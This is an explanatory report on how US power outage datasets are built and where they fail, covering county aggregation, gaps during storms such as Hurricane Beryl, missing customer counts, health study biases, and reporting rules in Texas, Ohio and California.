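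Some maps also count the same customers twice. According to Pacific Power's *about outage map*, an outage on a circuit that crosses a state border appears on both states' maps, each showing the total number of customers affected. If the outage affects 70 customers in one state and 30 in the other, a collector who adds the two maps' counts gets 200 instead of 100. The utility's separate list of outages avoids this by counting customers only in their own state.

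The scores measure how well a format suits county totals, so they can fall when a utility publishes more detail. If the EAGLE-I team finds that a utility offers points as well as county totals, it switches to the points, and the utility's score drops from 100 to 75. The Outage Data Initiative Nationwide, the voluntary federal project for a common format, has nearly the opposite preferences. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which runs EAGLE-I and also hosts the initiative's data, asks utilities for coordinates or polygons, accepts counties as the minimum and makes zip codes optional.

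### When an area crosses a county line

To split a zip code or polygon, EAGLE-I gives each county a share of the customers equal to its share of the land. If *N* customers lose power in an area of size *A*, and *a* of that area lies in a given county, the county receives

*n* = *N* × *a* / *A*.

Suppose 1,000 customers lose power in a town, but 80% of the polygon around them lies in the rural county next door. EAGLE-I records 800 of them in the rural county and 200 in the town's county. The state total is still right, but each county total is off by 800.

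Splitting outages by population would usually be more accurate, since most people in such a polygon live in the town. The Oak Ridge team already uses population to estimate each county's customers, but it wasn't using population to divide outages when Brelsford and colleagues described the method in 2024. They call the approach coarse, and the team collects county totals or points whenever it can.

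In 2019, a few large utilities switched from reporting outages by county to reporting them by irregular polygon. Only polygons that cross a county border cause errors, so the total error depends on how many do. Where polygons crossed a border, outages could appear to move from towns to the countryside that year even if the grid hadn't changed. Users can't easily check for this because the team publishes its precision scores only as averages for ten large federal emergency regions, partly to avoid releasing information about individual utilities.

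### The same total, different people

County totals also don't show how long each customer went without power, because successive counts may be of different customers. Suppose EAGLE-I records 2,000 customers without power in one county at every reading for ten days. They may be the same 2,000 customers throughout, or crews may have reconnected each group after a day, just as another 2,000 lost power, so that 20,000 customers went without for a day each. Both histories produce 960 identical readings and 480,000 customer-hours, but ten days without heating or a refrigerator is much worse than one. Merging AI incidents by model or cause could likewise hide whether the same people were harmed repeatedly.

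In rolling outages, the number of customers without power can stay steady while the customers affected change, though usually for much less than ten days. PowerOutage.us explains that a utility short of electricity cuts off some circuits for a set time, restores them and moves on to the next.

Finer locations would distinguish the two histories if the groups lived in different towns, but not if they lived on the same few streets. In the second case, a utility could give each outage an identifier that stays the same across updates. This would show when one outage ended and another began without naming any customer.

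The difference matters for health research. McBrien and colleagues note that 1,000 customer-hours in a day could mean 100 customers without power for ten hours or 1,000 without it for one. Only the ten-hour outage would exhaust a home ventilator battery that lasts eight hours. *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability* (Do, McBrien and colleagues, 2023) looks for periods of at least eight hours in which 0.1% of a county's customers had no power, but cautions that such a period could reflect one large outage or several small ones in different places.

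*The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations* (McBrien, Mork and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 million older Americans on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, and counts a county as exposed to an outage when at least 1% of its customers are without power. Emergency admissions for cardiovascular disease were 2% higher the day after such an outage, and respiratory admissions were 3% higher on the same day. But up to 99% of customers in an exposed county may never have lost power. If a tenth of the residents lost power and only they were affected, a 2% rise across the county would mean a 20% rise among them. The team repeated the analysis with cut-offs of 3% and 5% to reduce this dilution, but county totals still can't show which patients had lost power.

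New York State has a finer dataset, with counts every 30 minutes for 1,865 divisions, many about the size of a zip code. According to McBrien and colleagues' earlier simulation paper, almost all published studies of outages and health rely on this dataset, so their results may not apply elsewhere.

County totals still allow some sorting by place. *Extracting resilience events from utility outage data* groups outages that probably belong to the same storm. In the detailed Massachusetts records, grouping by time alone puts one set of 1,266 outages into a single event. Linking only outages within 10 kilometres of each other splits the set into 174 events, most of which contain a single outage.

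With EAGLE-I data, the method can check only whether two affected counties are neighbours. In one Iowa example, this check split an apparent event of 76 county-level episodes in 40 counties. The largest remaining group had 30 episodes and matched storm reports from the north-east of the state. Within a county, the method can't separate outages caused by a storm on one side from those caused by a failed transformer on the other. For Cook County, Illinois, one of two counties that Adhikari and colleagues studied, a single number covers Chicago and many of its suburbs.

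### What one utility's averages concealed

The three-year archive that Dunn and colleagues built at Berkeley provides the clearest evidence of what is lost when areas are merged. Their program visited the public outage pages of more than 30 utilities, which together served about 40% of US customers. Most of these utilities gave only totals by zip code, county or municipality. For their analysis, they chose one western utility that gave coordinates for each outage and collected 16 million observations from it at 120,000 points in time.

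They treated consecutive readings at the same coordinates as one interruption and sorted the coordinates into zip codes. For each zip code, they divided the total time customers spent without power by the number of customer interruptions to get the average time a customer waited for power to return. Across the whole utility, the average was 170 minutes, but in individual zip codes it ranged from 10 minutes to 1,000 (almost 17 hours).

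Some of that spread is probably due to chance. The team left out zip codes with fewer than 50 interruptions, which left 700 zip codes, but 50 is a small sample when most interruptions affect one customer. A single long outage at a few hundred homes could dominate the average for its zip code, so the extremes may reflect one bad storm rather than persistently slow repairs. A regulator who saw only the figure of 170 minutes would have no reason to investigate either possibility.

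Averaging over time loses just as much detail. The five worst days in the three years accounted for 20% of the time customers spent without power, and the 30 worst days accounted for half. About 70% of interruptions were shorter than the mean of 180 minutes, while nearly 8% left some customers without power for more than eight hours.

These differences affect decisions about where to spend money. Dunn and colleagues discuss an earlier study which found that burying power lines usually pays for itself in cities but not in the countryside. That study assumed that restoration takes equally long everywhere in a utility's territory. If power returns faster in cities, the benefit of burying lines there is smaller than the study estimated. But cities also have more businesses, which lose more money in an outage, so a finer analysis could instead raise the estimate. Finding out which effect is larger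 requires data on both location and type of customer.

### Reporting units that differ and change

The Berkeley team could choose a utility with precise locations, but a study of a whole state has to use whatever each utility publishes. Richards, Amiri and colleagues (2024), in *Association of social vulnerability factors with power outage burden in Washington state*, used PowerOutage.us data from 2018 to 2021 to ask whether disadvantaged communities had more outages. Of the 22 utilities in the raw data, seven reported only by county and 15 by smaller subdivisions, and these practices changed over time. The utilities had named the subdivisions for their own websites, often with names that did not match any recognisable place.

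The team therefore gave up the finer detail and used one total for each utility in each county. It excluded utilities with patchy data and based its main analysis on six utilities in 20 counties. Outages were more common where more than about 15% of people lived in poverty, but the relationship was irregular at lower poverty rates, and poverty had no clear link to how long outages lasted. Richards and colleagues suggest that mixing urban and rural areas within a county may partly explain such irregular results. Their data can't show whether poor neighbourhoods lose power more often than rich ones in the same county. Federal emergency reports couldn't supply the missing detail because they cover only major events, and their dates, times and counties were sometimes incomplete or wrong.

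Detailed polygons can show differences in reliability between nearby homes, which a county total would hide. The blogger srcramer wanted to know whether the power was more reliable a few blocks from home in the Berkeley Hills. srcramer's *Methods for Nine Months of Unplanned PG&E Electricity Outages* describes a map built from a California state feed, in which PG&E was the only utility to supply polygons. The map shows many more outages at srcramer's house than at a friend's nearby, and the friend's electricity usage records are consistent with the map.

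The polygons also contain errors that a county total would have hidden. They show 193 hours of outages in parts of the Yosemite Wilderness, which has no electric service. One polygon covers six houses, although the utility's entry lists only one affected customer.

### The missing denominator

An outage affecting 500 customers is far more serious in a district of 600 than in a city of 300,000, yet many utilities do not publish the number of customers they serve in each area. Dunn and colleagues knew the number of customers served only for the territory as a whole, so they could not calculate SAIDI or SAIFI by zip code. They could still calculate waiting times by zip code, because those require data only on interrupted customers.

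EAGLE-I fills this gap with estimates, some of which are plainly wrong. Golkar and colleagues found 79 counties where the number of customers reported without power at some point exceeded the total number of customers, by up to 12.5 times. The customer estimate may be too low, or the outages may belong to another county. If the rural county in the invented example has 500 customers, the 800 customers without power that EAGLE-I assigns to it are 160% of its total.

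Impossible percentages are easy to recognize as errors, but a wrong customer estimate can also produce a plausible percentage. If a county has 10,000 customers but is estimated to have 5,000, an outage of 2,000 customers will appear to affect 40% of the county instead of 20%, and nothing in the data will look odd.

McBrien and colleagues (2026) rejected PowerOutage.us's counts of customers served because they often differed by orders of magnitude across months and years. Instead, they divided each state's customers among its counties according to the number of households and businesses. Richards and colleagues tested this kind of estimate against figures from Washington's utilities and found that it tended to be too low in small counties.

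In Ferry County, the estimate was 3,526 customers, while the utilities' figures totaled 5,153. But PowerOutage.us tracked utilities that served only about 1,828 of them, so the estimate was almost double the number of customers whose outages could appear in that dataset. If every tracked customer lost power, a researcher using the estimate would conclude that about half the county was affected. Dividing by the utilities' total would give 35%, which is also misleading because the other customers' status is unknown.

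Golkar and colleagues considered using the largest outage recorded in each county as the denominator. But in many counties that outage occurred in 2024, the year they had reserved for testing their forecasts, so the denominator would have contained information about the outages to be predicted. They used the number of housing units instead, which also produces some percentages above 100. This worked well for at least one large county, Harris County, Texas, where the calculated peak during Hurricane Beryl was consistent with the local utility's report that about 88% of customers had lost power.

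This estimation would be unnecessary if utilities published the number of customers served for each area in which they report outages. Richards and colleagues want regulators to require both figures for census tracts, which are roughly the size of a neighbourhood, or for the smaller block groups within them.

### Privacy and safety

Utilities have a good reason not to publish exact outage locations. Most interruptions in Dunn and colleagues' data affected a single customer, so a precise map would mostly mark individual homes or businesses. Anyone who saved copies of the map could build a permanent record of when a particular house lost power.

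Pacific Power says it blurs outage locations to protect privacy, and Evergy says it does so for customers' safety. PowerOutage.us says that most utilities provide no addresses and that it does not collect them from the few that do. Practice varies, though. Hawaiian Electric's *Customer Service* page explains that an outage affecting one customer appears as a small circle, while larger outages appear as polygons.

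These concerns justify blurring the location of a single house, but not publishing only county totals or withholding the number of customers served. Even Texas requires only an "approximate location" on the map. The Outage Data Initiative Nationwide forbids personally identifiable information but still prefers coordinates or polygons. It also distinguishes a private feed for emergency managers, preferably in real time, from a public feed with a 15-minute delay. A utility could use the same arrangement to give responders more precise locations than it gives the public.

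In a remote area with only a few customers, a count of one customer without power might identify the household, so the utility would have to merge that area with a neighbouring one before publishing the count. The same count in a census tract with 1,500 customers would not identify the household.

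## When does the record go silent, and can a gap be told from a quiet day?

An outage map can also fail, and a severe storm makes failure more likely because huge numbers of customers try to load the page at once. Anyone who later uses the data has to decide whether a blank means that nobody lost power or that the collector got no reading.

### Houston without a map

CenterPoint Energy delivers electricity to about 2.8 million customers in and around Houston. In May 2024 a derecho, a fast-moving line of violent windstorms, cut power to nearly a million of them, according to KERA News' *Houston power outages*. CenterPoint Energy (2024) later told the Texas regulator that its outage map began to malfunction at about 7 p.m. on 16 May. So many people were visiting the page that it became inaccessible, and the company took it offline.

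CenterPoint planned to launch a replacement by 1 August and had no substitute ready in the meantime. PA Consulting's *Hurricane Beryl After-Action Report* (2024), which CenterPoint commissioned, criticises the lack of a substitute. It points out that the company put up a partial map within about two days of the next big storm, so the company could have had one ready beforehand.

That storm was Hurricane Beryl, which struck on 8 July. About 2.26 million CenterPoint customers lost power, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Only 42% of customers had signed up for the company's phone, text and email alerts, and limited bandwidth delayed many of the messages. On 9 July its call centre received 426,456 calls, nearly 1,000 per agent even at its full strength of 441 agents.

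Some residents used the app of Whataburger, a hamburger chain with more than 100 restaurants in the area, to judge where the power was on. The app marks open branches in orange and closed ones in grey, and a Houston man's post pointing this out went viral. Rogelberg (2024), in *A power company's app couldn't keep up after Hurricane Beryl*, quotes the chain's president warning that the app gives only "a general idea of power availability". A restaurant with power may be closed because its staff can't get to work, and the houses near an open one may be on a different line.

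CenterPoint posted its partial map late on 9 July, according to KERA News, or around 10 July, according to PA Consulting. It showed which areas had power, which ones the company was still assessing and where it had assigned crews. Staff updated the map by hand at least once a day, and some customers doubted its accuracy. The full replacement went live on 1 August, 11 weeks after the trouble began. CenterPoint said the new map ran on cloud-based technology to handle heavy demand.

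On the morning of the hurricane, Houston Landing reported that CenterPoint's Storm Center page still showed the total number of customers without power and the number restored in the past 24 hours, updated every 15 minutes. PA Consulting, however, lists a page with these two counts among the substitutes introduced around 10 July. People could use the total to follow the recovery of the whole system, but not to check whether a particular neighbourhood had power.

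PA Consulting found that the loss of CenterPoint's public map did not affect operations, because employees used other systems to track outages. The regulator's investigation concluded that customers "could not get critical information" and suggested a law entitling them to it, according to The Texas Tribune's *Public Utility Commission releases investigative report on CenterPoint Energy's Hurricane Beryl response* (2024). The state's map requirement followed in 2025.

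A dataset built only from the public outage maps would have had no data for Houston during Hurricane Beryl. The neighbouring utilities Entergy and TNMP still had maps, so anyone who read the missing data as zero outages would have concluded that the hurricane spared the city and hit its outskirts. EAGLE-I must have had another source, because Golkar and colleagues found a plausible outage peak for Harris County in its files. According to Brelsford and colleagues, the Oak Ridge team sometimes takes figures from a utility's social media posts when its map fails. The team doesn't label these or its other corrections, so a user can't tell whether the Houston figures are automatic readings or someone's estimate.

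### Why a blank can mean two things

EAGLE-I's files for 2014 to 2022 contain no zeros. A county has no row for 3:00 if nobody there is without power at that time, or if the utility's page fails to load. Brelsford and colleagues state that they do not distinguish between the two cases.

With 3,044 counties and 35,040 quarter-hours in a year, a complete file for 2022 would have about 107 million rows, but the actual file has 25.8 million. Most of the missing rows are presumably quarter-hours without outages, but the file doesn't distinguish these from gaps in the data. Similarly, if an AI developer posted no incidents for a month, readers couldn't tell whether none had occurred or some had gone unreported.

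Later files contain some zeros, though far too few to solve the problem. Golkar and colleagues divided the years 2022 to 2024 into six-hour windows, which gave 13.2 million windows across 3,031 counties. Only about 559,000 of them had a recorded zero, while 7.1 million had no record at all. The team compared three ways of handling the blanks:

- Repeating the last reading until the next one arrives. This raised the number of windows in which the count reached 5% of a county's housing units from 132,919 to 182,313. The extra events matched an independent storm record only about half as often as the others, so most of them were probably outages that had ended during the gap.
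- Counting every blank as zero. The number of windows with large outages stayed the same, but the data now contained 7.1 million quiet windows that nobody had observed.
- Leaving the blanks out, which is what the team chose.

Leaving out the blank windows is the most honest option, but it doesn't settle how common outages are. After the team dropped the counties that reported on fewer than half of all days, 46% of the windows were still blank, and outage events made up 2.03% of the rest. If all the blank windows were quiet, the true share is about 1.1%. If some of them had unrecorded outages, the share is higher and could exceed 2.03%.

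*Operational early warning of thunderstorm-driven power outages from open data* (2025), a study of Michigan, also warns that a zero may be a missed reading. It addresses this by comparing EAGLE-I with the emergency reports that utilities file on form OE-417. The comparison can expose a gap during a very large outage, but not during the great majority of outages, which are too small for the form.

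The Oak Ridge team checks for gaps more directly. Every week it lists the utilities that have reported no outages for seven days, runs their parsers by hand and compares the results with the maps. During the annual check, it monitors any utility that has reported no outages for a month. If a second month passes without one, it investigates whether the map or the parser has failed. A week without a reported outage is immediately suspicious at a utility with a million customers but may be genuine at a cooperative with 3,000, so a map or parser failure at the cooperative can probably go unnoticed for longer.

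### When the collector can't read the page

From 2017 to 2022, EAGLE-I logged about 1.1 million collection errors in more than 70 million visits to utility websites, or roughly 1.6%. Nearly half were parser errors, and a quarter were failed connections. Both are typical of a page that has moved or changed its format. Most types of error lose the utility's entire reading, but some lose only part of it, such as when a utility swaps an outage's latitude and longitude and the parser can't place it in any county.

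The log also includes 60,001 timeouts. EAGLE-I limits how long it waits for each page to load, so that one slow site doesn't hold up the rest. Brelsford and colleagues say that timeouts typically happen when a map shows many outages or has many visitors, as in extreme weather, and that the next visit, 15 minutes later, usually picks up the missed data. That works only if the page has recovered by then, and CenterPoint's page in May 2024 did not recover.

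On average, fewer than one visit in 1,000 timed out, or about 30 visits per website per year, which amounts to seven and a half hours of data. Losing those hours would hardly matter if they were scattered over the year, but if they all fell on the evening of the worst storm, the dataset would miss the peak of the year's largest outage.

The closest thing to a public record of these failures is EAGLE-I's Data Quality Index, which the team calculates as

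0.4*S* + 0.3*E* + 0.2*C* + 0.1*P*.

*S* is the share of scheduled readings that finished without an error, *E* the share of time the parsers were on, *C* the share of customers whose utilities are in the system, and *P* the precision of the locations. The team puts each on a scale from 0 to 100 and gives the most weight to *S* and *E* because it considers them the best signs of how well the data match real conditions.

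The index can show that one region's data are better than another's. It can't show whether a particular county's data were missing on a particular night, because the team publishes it, like the precision scores, only as one figure per year for each large federal region. Even the annual figures can mislead. In 2020, *E* fell sharply in Region 1, in the Northeast, after a joint feed absorbed a large utility, even though that utility's customers were covered for more than 99% of the year. A parser that reads an abandoned page without a technical error also presumably counts as a success.

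### Who is missing for years

Some counties are missing from the data for much longer than a storm lasts. EAGLE-I had no data for 1,072 counties in 2014 and still had none for 182 in 2022. The utilities missing from the data are mostly small, rural or municipal.

*Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability* reports that PowerOutage.us data from 2018 to 2020 captured 84.4% of investor-owned utilities, which tend to serve large populations, but only 59.4% of cooperatives, which typically serve rural areas. In Montana, 98% of counties had no reliable data in any of the three years, as did 93% in Alaska and 72% in Utah.

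The study counted a county's data as reliable for a given year if its feeds reported at least half of the time and covered at least half of its customers. A county that barely met both conditions could therefore have data for only about a quarter of its customers' total hours that year. Even with this lenient standard, the researchers excluded 563 of the 3,010 counties with some data, including many in the Midwest and the Mountain West. The remaining 2,447 were home to 73.7% of the US population.

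These absences can distort comparisons between places. The study found that the counties where the largest share of Medicare patients use electric medical equipment had a median of one outage of eight hours or more per year, compared with two in other counties. Many of the counties with high equipment use are in the Mountain West, so patchy reporting may account for part of the difference.

Coverage can also shrink. In 2020, EAGLE-I covered between 48% and 68% of Alaska's customers, and Brelsford and colleagues suspect that the system lost data from one large utility for part of the year. A drop in Alaska's recorded outages during those months would not show that fewer outages occurred.

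Researchers tend to study places with good data. Adhikari and colleagues chose the counties that contain Chicago and Miami because several rural counties had intermittent or missing records, while EAGLE-I covered about 98% of customers in Illinois and Florida. That was sensible for a study of statistical methods, but if everyone does the same, most of what is known about outages will be about cities.

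### What missing hours do to a health study

McBrien and colleagues tested whether a study of outages and hospital admissions could still get the right answer when outage data were missing. Some counties in their PowerOutage.us data lacked up to 70% of hours, because a utility had no website or its site was offline for long periods. They ran the test on the 100 simulated counties described earlier, whose outages they had drawn from the real data.

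On an ordinary day, 0.1% of a county's customers went to hospital. On a day with an outage of at least eight hours, the rate was 1% higher, or 0.101%. The team then deleted random hours from some counties' data, replaced them with zeros, and estimated the effect of outages on admissions from the altered data. It repeated every scenario 100 times.

| Counties missing 80% of their hours | Average error in the estimated effect | Share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect |
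|---|---|---|
| None | +0.4% | 94% |
| 20% | −13% | 96% |
| 50% | −33% | 82% |
| 80% | −54% | 64% |

In the worst case, a true increase of 1% in admissions would appear on average as an increase of about 0.46%. The estimates shrink because a missing hour recorded as zero can hide a long outage. If the fifth hour of a nine-hour outage is missing, the data show two four-hour outages, both too short to count. The day is then grouped with the quiet days used for comparison, and its extra admissions make the two groups look more alike than they are.

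The error in a single study could be much larger than the average error, with a standard deviation of around 40 percentage points in every row of the table. When the team made the true effect five times as large, the average error barely changed, but in the worst case only 18% of the confidence intervals contained the true effect. A larger effect gives more precise estimates, so the intervals were narrower but still centered on the wrong value.

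Counting outages that were too short to do harm caused a larger error in the study than gaps did. As described earlier, it made the estimate 65% too low even with complete data. A researcher with good coverage who misjudges how long an outage must last to do harm can therefore get a worse estimate than one with poor coverage who judges it correctly.

McBrien and colleagues conclude that the data are usable if researchers leave out the counties with the most missing hours. Dropping counties that lack more than half of their hours would still leave about 70% of the US population. But the results would then apply only to places with good reporting, which are disproportionately urban. They advise researchers to check how the excluded counties differ.

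### Gaps that depend on the outage

The simulations deleted hours at random, but real gaps differ in two ways. First, they come in long blocks. If four fifths of hours go missing independently, the chance that any given run of eight hours survives is 0.2 to the eighth power, or about one in 390,000, so almost no long outage in an affected county would survive intact. If the same number of hours went missing in a few long blocks placed at random, about a fifth of the long outages would survive intact. The simulations may therefore exaggerate the harm in this respect.

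The more serious difference is that real gaps may cluster in big storms. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, as when an outage map fails because two million people are without power. McBrien and colleagues have noticed utility websites going down during large outages, although they call this anecdotal, and PA Consulting says that other utilities' trackers have also struggled in major storms. These reports, together with the cause that Brelsford and colleagues give for timeouts, make clustering likely, but none of the three sources measures how common it is.

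Even slight clustering of gaps on the worst days could matter a lot, because a few days account for much of the harm. At the western utility whose page the Berkeley team copied for three years, the five worst days accounted for 20% of the time customers spent without power. A collector that missed only those five days would have data for 99.5% of days but only 80% of the time without power.

McBrien and colleagues did not simulate such gaps, and they warn that the resulting bias "could be substantial in either direction". Suppose a storm cuts power to 400,000 customers and leads to 400 extra hospital admissions, one per 1,000 customers. If the page is down for the whole storm and a researcher reads the gap as zero, the 400 admissions seem to have happened on a quiet day, and outages look less dangerous than they are. But if the page fails only at the peak and the highest surviving reading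 is 100,000, the researcher will calculate four admissions per 1,000 customers, four times the true rate.

Oak Ridge could probably find out how closely the gaps in EAGLE-I track storms, because the system records the type of error at every visit. It could start by comparing the dates of the timeouts with a storm record. Outsiders can't do this because the team has published only the total for each type of error and the yearly averages for each region.

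## What happened when outage reporting was standardised or made compulsory?

In recent years the United States has tried both a common format for outage reports and compulsory outage maps, and under each, utilities have kept much of their earlier freedom to choose what they report. A common format standardises how utilities describe an outage, but not which outages they include. A regulator can also require every utility to publish a map while letting each one decide what to show on it.

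### A voluntary standard

The Outage Data Initiative Nationwide (ODIN), a voluntary federal project to create a common format for outage data, began with a 2018 effort to build a single outage map for Washington State. According to ODIN, some utilities announce outages only on Twitter or Facebook, others share nothing, and the rest use formats that don't match.

ODIN accepts data in two formats, the Common Information Model, which is an international standard, and MultiSpeak, which the national association of rural electric cooperatives developed and which small utilities often already have in their software. A program that can read both formats can read every participant's feed, even after utilities redesign their websites. EAGLE-I can now take in ODIN data, which should spare its team some of the work of repairing parsers.

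Neither format sets a reporting threshold. Apart from its rules on location and privacy, ODIN calls for data "already publicly shared by the utility". A utility that leaves outages affecting fewer than 25 customers off its map could apparently omit them from its feed and still comply. Utilities also choose how often to update their data. Some participants send new data whenever their outage management system refreshes, and others every 5, 10 or 15 minutes.

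In November 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy called on utilities to join the network. In December, the White House announced that 35 had committed in less than three weeks, including PG&E, Southern California Edison, Consolidated Edison and National Grid. These pledges raised the number of customers in the network by more than 400%, to over 43 million, about a quarter of the US total, so it must have had no more than about nine million before the call.

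Thirteen software vendors also promised to include ODIN in their standard products. That may matter more in the long run, because a rural cooperative that publishes no live data is more likely to buy software with a built-in feed than to write its own.

Federal grants gave utilities another reason to sign up. The Department of Energy made ODIN a "program policy factor" for $2.5 billion in grid resilience grants, meaning officials may weigh it when they choose between applicants. Supriya Chinthavali, a group leader at Oak Ridge, told utilities in T&D World that the factor was "committing to ODIN". On that wording, a utility could earn credit before it had sent any data.

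### Pledges and working feeds

A utility joins ODIN by sending a participation letter. A short meeting follows if the utility needs one, and testing can begin within two weeks. ODIN advertises that the connection can take as little as 30 minutes to set up. Its published totals count participants, some of which may not have a working feed.

CenterPoint, an early adopter on the White House list, left its customers without an outage map for weeks in 2024. A separate data feed might have survived the rush of visitors that brought down the public page, but being on the list is not evidence that CenterPoint was running one. Hawaiian Electric, also on the list, pledged in 2022 to share real-time data, but two years later its website still carried a notice that Maui County had no outage management system, the software that normally supplies ODIN's data.

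ODIN's *Outage Data Initiative Nationwide* (2025), a presentation to utilities, gives more recent totals of over 155 utilities in 47 states, over 47 million customers and 16 vendors. That is about 5% of the country's roughly 3,000 utilities and about 30% of customers, based on EAGLE-I's figures for the national total. Since December 2022, the network has gained around 50 utilities but only about four million customers, so most of those that joined must be small. Data from small utilities are also the hardest to get elsewhere.

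EAGLE-I, by contrast, was already collecting data on 146 million customers in 2022 by copying public web pages. ODIN's data are better structured but cover about a third as many customers. They can also be harder to obtain than a web page, since prospective subscribers must explain their intended use in two sentences and wait for the ODIN team's approval.

### Texas makes the map compulsory

Texas went further after CenterPoint's map failed. The Public Utility Commission of Texas published a draft rule on 30 August 2024, less than eight weeks after Hurricane Beryl, and approved the final version on 13 February 2025, according to its newsletter, *PUCurrenT* (2025). A utility that breaks the rule faces penalties of up to $25,000 per violation per day.

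The rule requires an "accurate and publicly available" outage map or tracker in English and Spanish. For each active outage, it must show:

- the approximate location
- when the utility received a report of the outage or otherwise identified it
- the estimated time of restoration
- the general status of the repair
- when the utility last updated the information.

The Texas rule's list of required items does not include the number of customers affected. EAGLE-I and PowerOutage.us both depend on that number, so a utility could stop publishing it and still comply with every item, but its data would be useless to both. The omission makes sense given the rule's main purpose, which the Public Utility Commission of Texas describes as telling customers whether their homes and businesses have power. A customer deciding whether to go home needs to know where the outage is and when power will be restored,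 but not how many others are affected.

The rule also exempts municipal utilities and cooperatives, so Austin Energy's map, for example, is still voluntary. The rule covers CenterPoint, Oncor and TNMP, but all three had maps before it existed, so the mandate applies mainly where publication was already normal.

Before adopting the rule, the commission answered comments from utilities, electricity retailers and others. Several of them concerned the choices that shape outage data.

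| Request | Who made it | The commission's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the size and duration of outage that a map must show | Texas Public Power Association | Declined |
| Set accuracy standards | Alliance for Retail Markets | Declined as premature |
| Say how often the map must update, so that it includes new buildings | Texas Energy Association for Marketers | Required new addresses "as soon as practicable" but set no interval for outages |
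| Accept approximate locations | TNMP and Oncor | Agreed |
| Accept a general restoration estimate for a whole area | Oncor | Declined |
| Let customers check their own address without signing up for alerts | Texas Energy Association for Marketers | Declined, because utilities may want identification for safety reasons |

The Texas Public Power Association, which represents city-owned utilities, gave the example of an outage that affects one customer for one hour. The rule covers "each active outage", so read literally, it requires the map to show that outage. The commission declined to set a threshold, but added that it expected as much granularity "as is reasonably practicable" and would use its enforcement discretion.

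A rule without a threshold therefore does not clearly require utilities to report every outage. A utility that leaves out every outage of fewer than ten customers may be breaking the rule, or it may be doing what the commission considers practicable. Two utilities could make opposite choices and each believe it was complying. An analyst comparing their maps would face the same problem as before the mandate.

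The same section of the Texas code requires utilities to notify the commission of a "significant interruption". One test is a loss of service to 20% of a utility's customers, or to 20,000 customers if the utility serves more than 200,000. Another is an interruption of an hour or more that affects a "critical load", which includes hospitals and customers with life-sustaining equipment at home. On that wording, an hour without power at a single such home is significant. The definition takes account of who loses power as well as how many, but it applies to notices to the commission and not to the public map.

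The accuracy standards that the Alliance for Retail Markets wanted would also have covered how fast a map loads, how many users it can handle and how reliable its restoration estimates are. CenterPoint's map had failed to load and crashed under heavy demand, but the rule Texas adopted in response includes no test of whether a map can handle that demand.

The rule at least makes map failures easier to trace. A utility must post planned maintenance of its map on its website and normally give the commission seven days' notice. If the map fails unexpectedly, the utility must notify the commission in writing as soon as reasonably practicable. A researcher who obtained these notices could distinguish some of the gaps in a dataset from days with few or no outages, although the rule does not require utilities to publish notices of unexpected failures.

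The commission has also asked the state legislature for money to build a statewide outage tracker. The rule prescribes no data format, so unless the utilities agree to send standardised feeds, whoever builds the tracker will have to reconcile maps of different designs, as the EAGLE-I team does.

### Ohio argues over which interruptions count

In Ohio, the dispute was about annual reliability reports, which are meant to show regulators where the grid needs work. House Bill 15, which took effect in August 2025, requires utilities to report more detail, such as the share of customers who experience long interruptions and the circuits with persistent problems. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) must then publish a statewide report each year.

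Ohio's law left some of the details of outage reporting to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), although some legislators thought it had settled which outages utilities must report. A summary of the law in *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Demand PUCO Enforce New Utility Reliability Rules* (Ohio House of Representatives, 2025) says that "all outages are to be reported". By October, according to *OMA Urges PUCO to Clarify Grid Reliability Reporting Requirements for Ohio Utilities* (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2025), some utilities were proposing to leave out interruptions due to major weather, and manufacturers were asking PUCO to confirm that utilities must report every interruption, including those under five minutes.

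PUCO's newsletter *Resolutions you can stick to* reports that the commission adopted its proposed process "with some of the suggested changes". The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PUCO Reliability Reporting Rules for Utilities Leave Certain Power Outages Unreported* (2026) says that PUCO accepted only the changes that utilities supported and rejected calls for circuit-level figures that include short interruptions, major events and transmission failures. The two accounts are compatible. The association has a stake in the matter because even a brief interruption can stop a production line.

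Under the Ohio Administrative Code (2024), utilities already had to file annual reliability indices both with and without major events and transmission outages. A 2023 text of the same rule, published by Justia, also requires utilities to report the total number of momentary interruptions "where practicable". These figures cover a utility's whole system, but the manufacturers wanted data on the individual circuits that supply their factories.

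There is a reasonable case for excluding major events. One hurricane can swamp a year's figures and hide a slow decline in everyday maintenance. To decide which days to exclude, the Ohio Administrative Code uses a formula from the IEEE 1366 standard. It takes the natural logarithm of the utility's SAIDI for each day of the past five years, and calculates the mean *α* and the standard deviation *β* of those logarithms. A day is a major event if its SAIDI exceeds

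*T* = exp(*α* + 2.5*β*).

Suppose a utility's average customer loses 0.2 minutes of power on a typical day, so *α* is the logarithm of 0.2, and *β* is 1.2. The threshold is then 0.2 × e³, or about 4 minutes. A steadier utility with the same typical day but a *β* of 0.8 has a threshold of 0.2 × e², or about 1.5 minutes. If the average customer of each utility loses three minutes of power on the day of a storm, the first utility must count that day in its ordinary figures and the second may leave it out. The same definition therefore produces different thresholds for the two utilities, and each threshold changes as new years replace old ones.

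If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, the formula excludes about 0.6% of days, or slightly more than two a year. Those days can account for much of the time customers spend without power, and in 2024 major events accounted for most of the national average.

The manufacturers' association gives the example of Columbus in the summer of 2022, when American Electric Power shut off electricity to roughly 600,000 customers, by the association's count, and left many without it for days during one of the year's hottest weeks. The association says that reports under PUCO's rules would show the city's circuits improving from 2021 to 2022. That could be accurate for everyday reliability, but anyone who saw only that figure would badly misjudge the year. Publishing the figures both with and without major events would avoid the problem with little extra work, since a utility has to identify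 those events before it can exclude them.

### California lets the utilities write the first draft

California's regulator has gone furthest towards a common definition. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting Unified Investor-Owned Utility Customer Reliability Report* (2026), approved on 13 August, requires PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric to use one template for their annual reports. The commission had the three companies draft the template, then invited objections from consumer advocates, local governments and others.

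Some gaps in the draft were large. The table of individual outages omitted how long each one lasted. The draft also classed shutoffs that utilities order to prevent wildfires as unplanned, although the commission had ruled in 2019 that they were planned. It did not separately list "fast-trip" outages, which happen on lines where the utility has set its protective equipment to cut power more quickly than usual. The commission ordered the companies to report start and end times and to identify both kinds of outage separately. For each outage, they also had to report the number of affected customers with medical needs, based on their status at the time.

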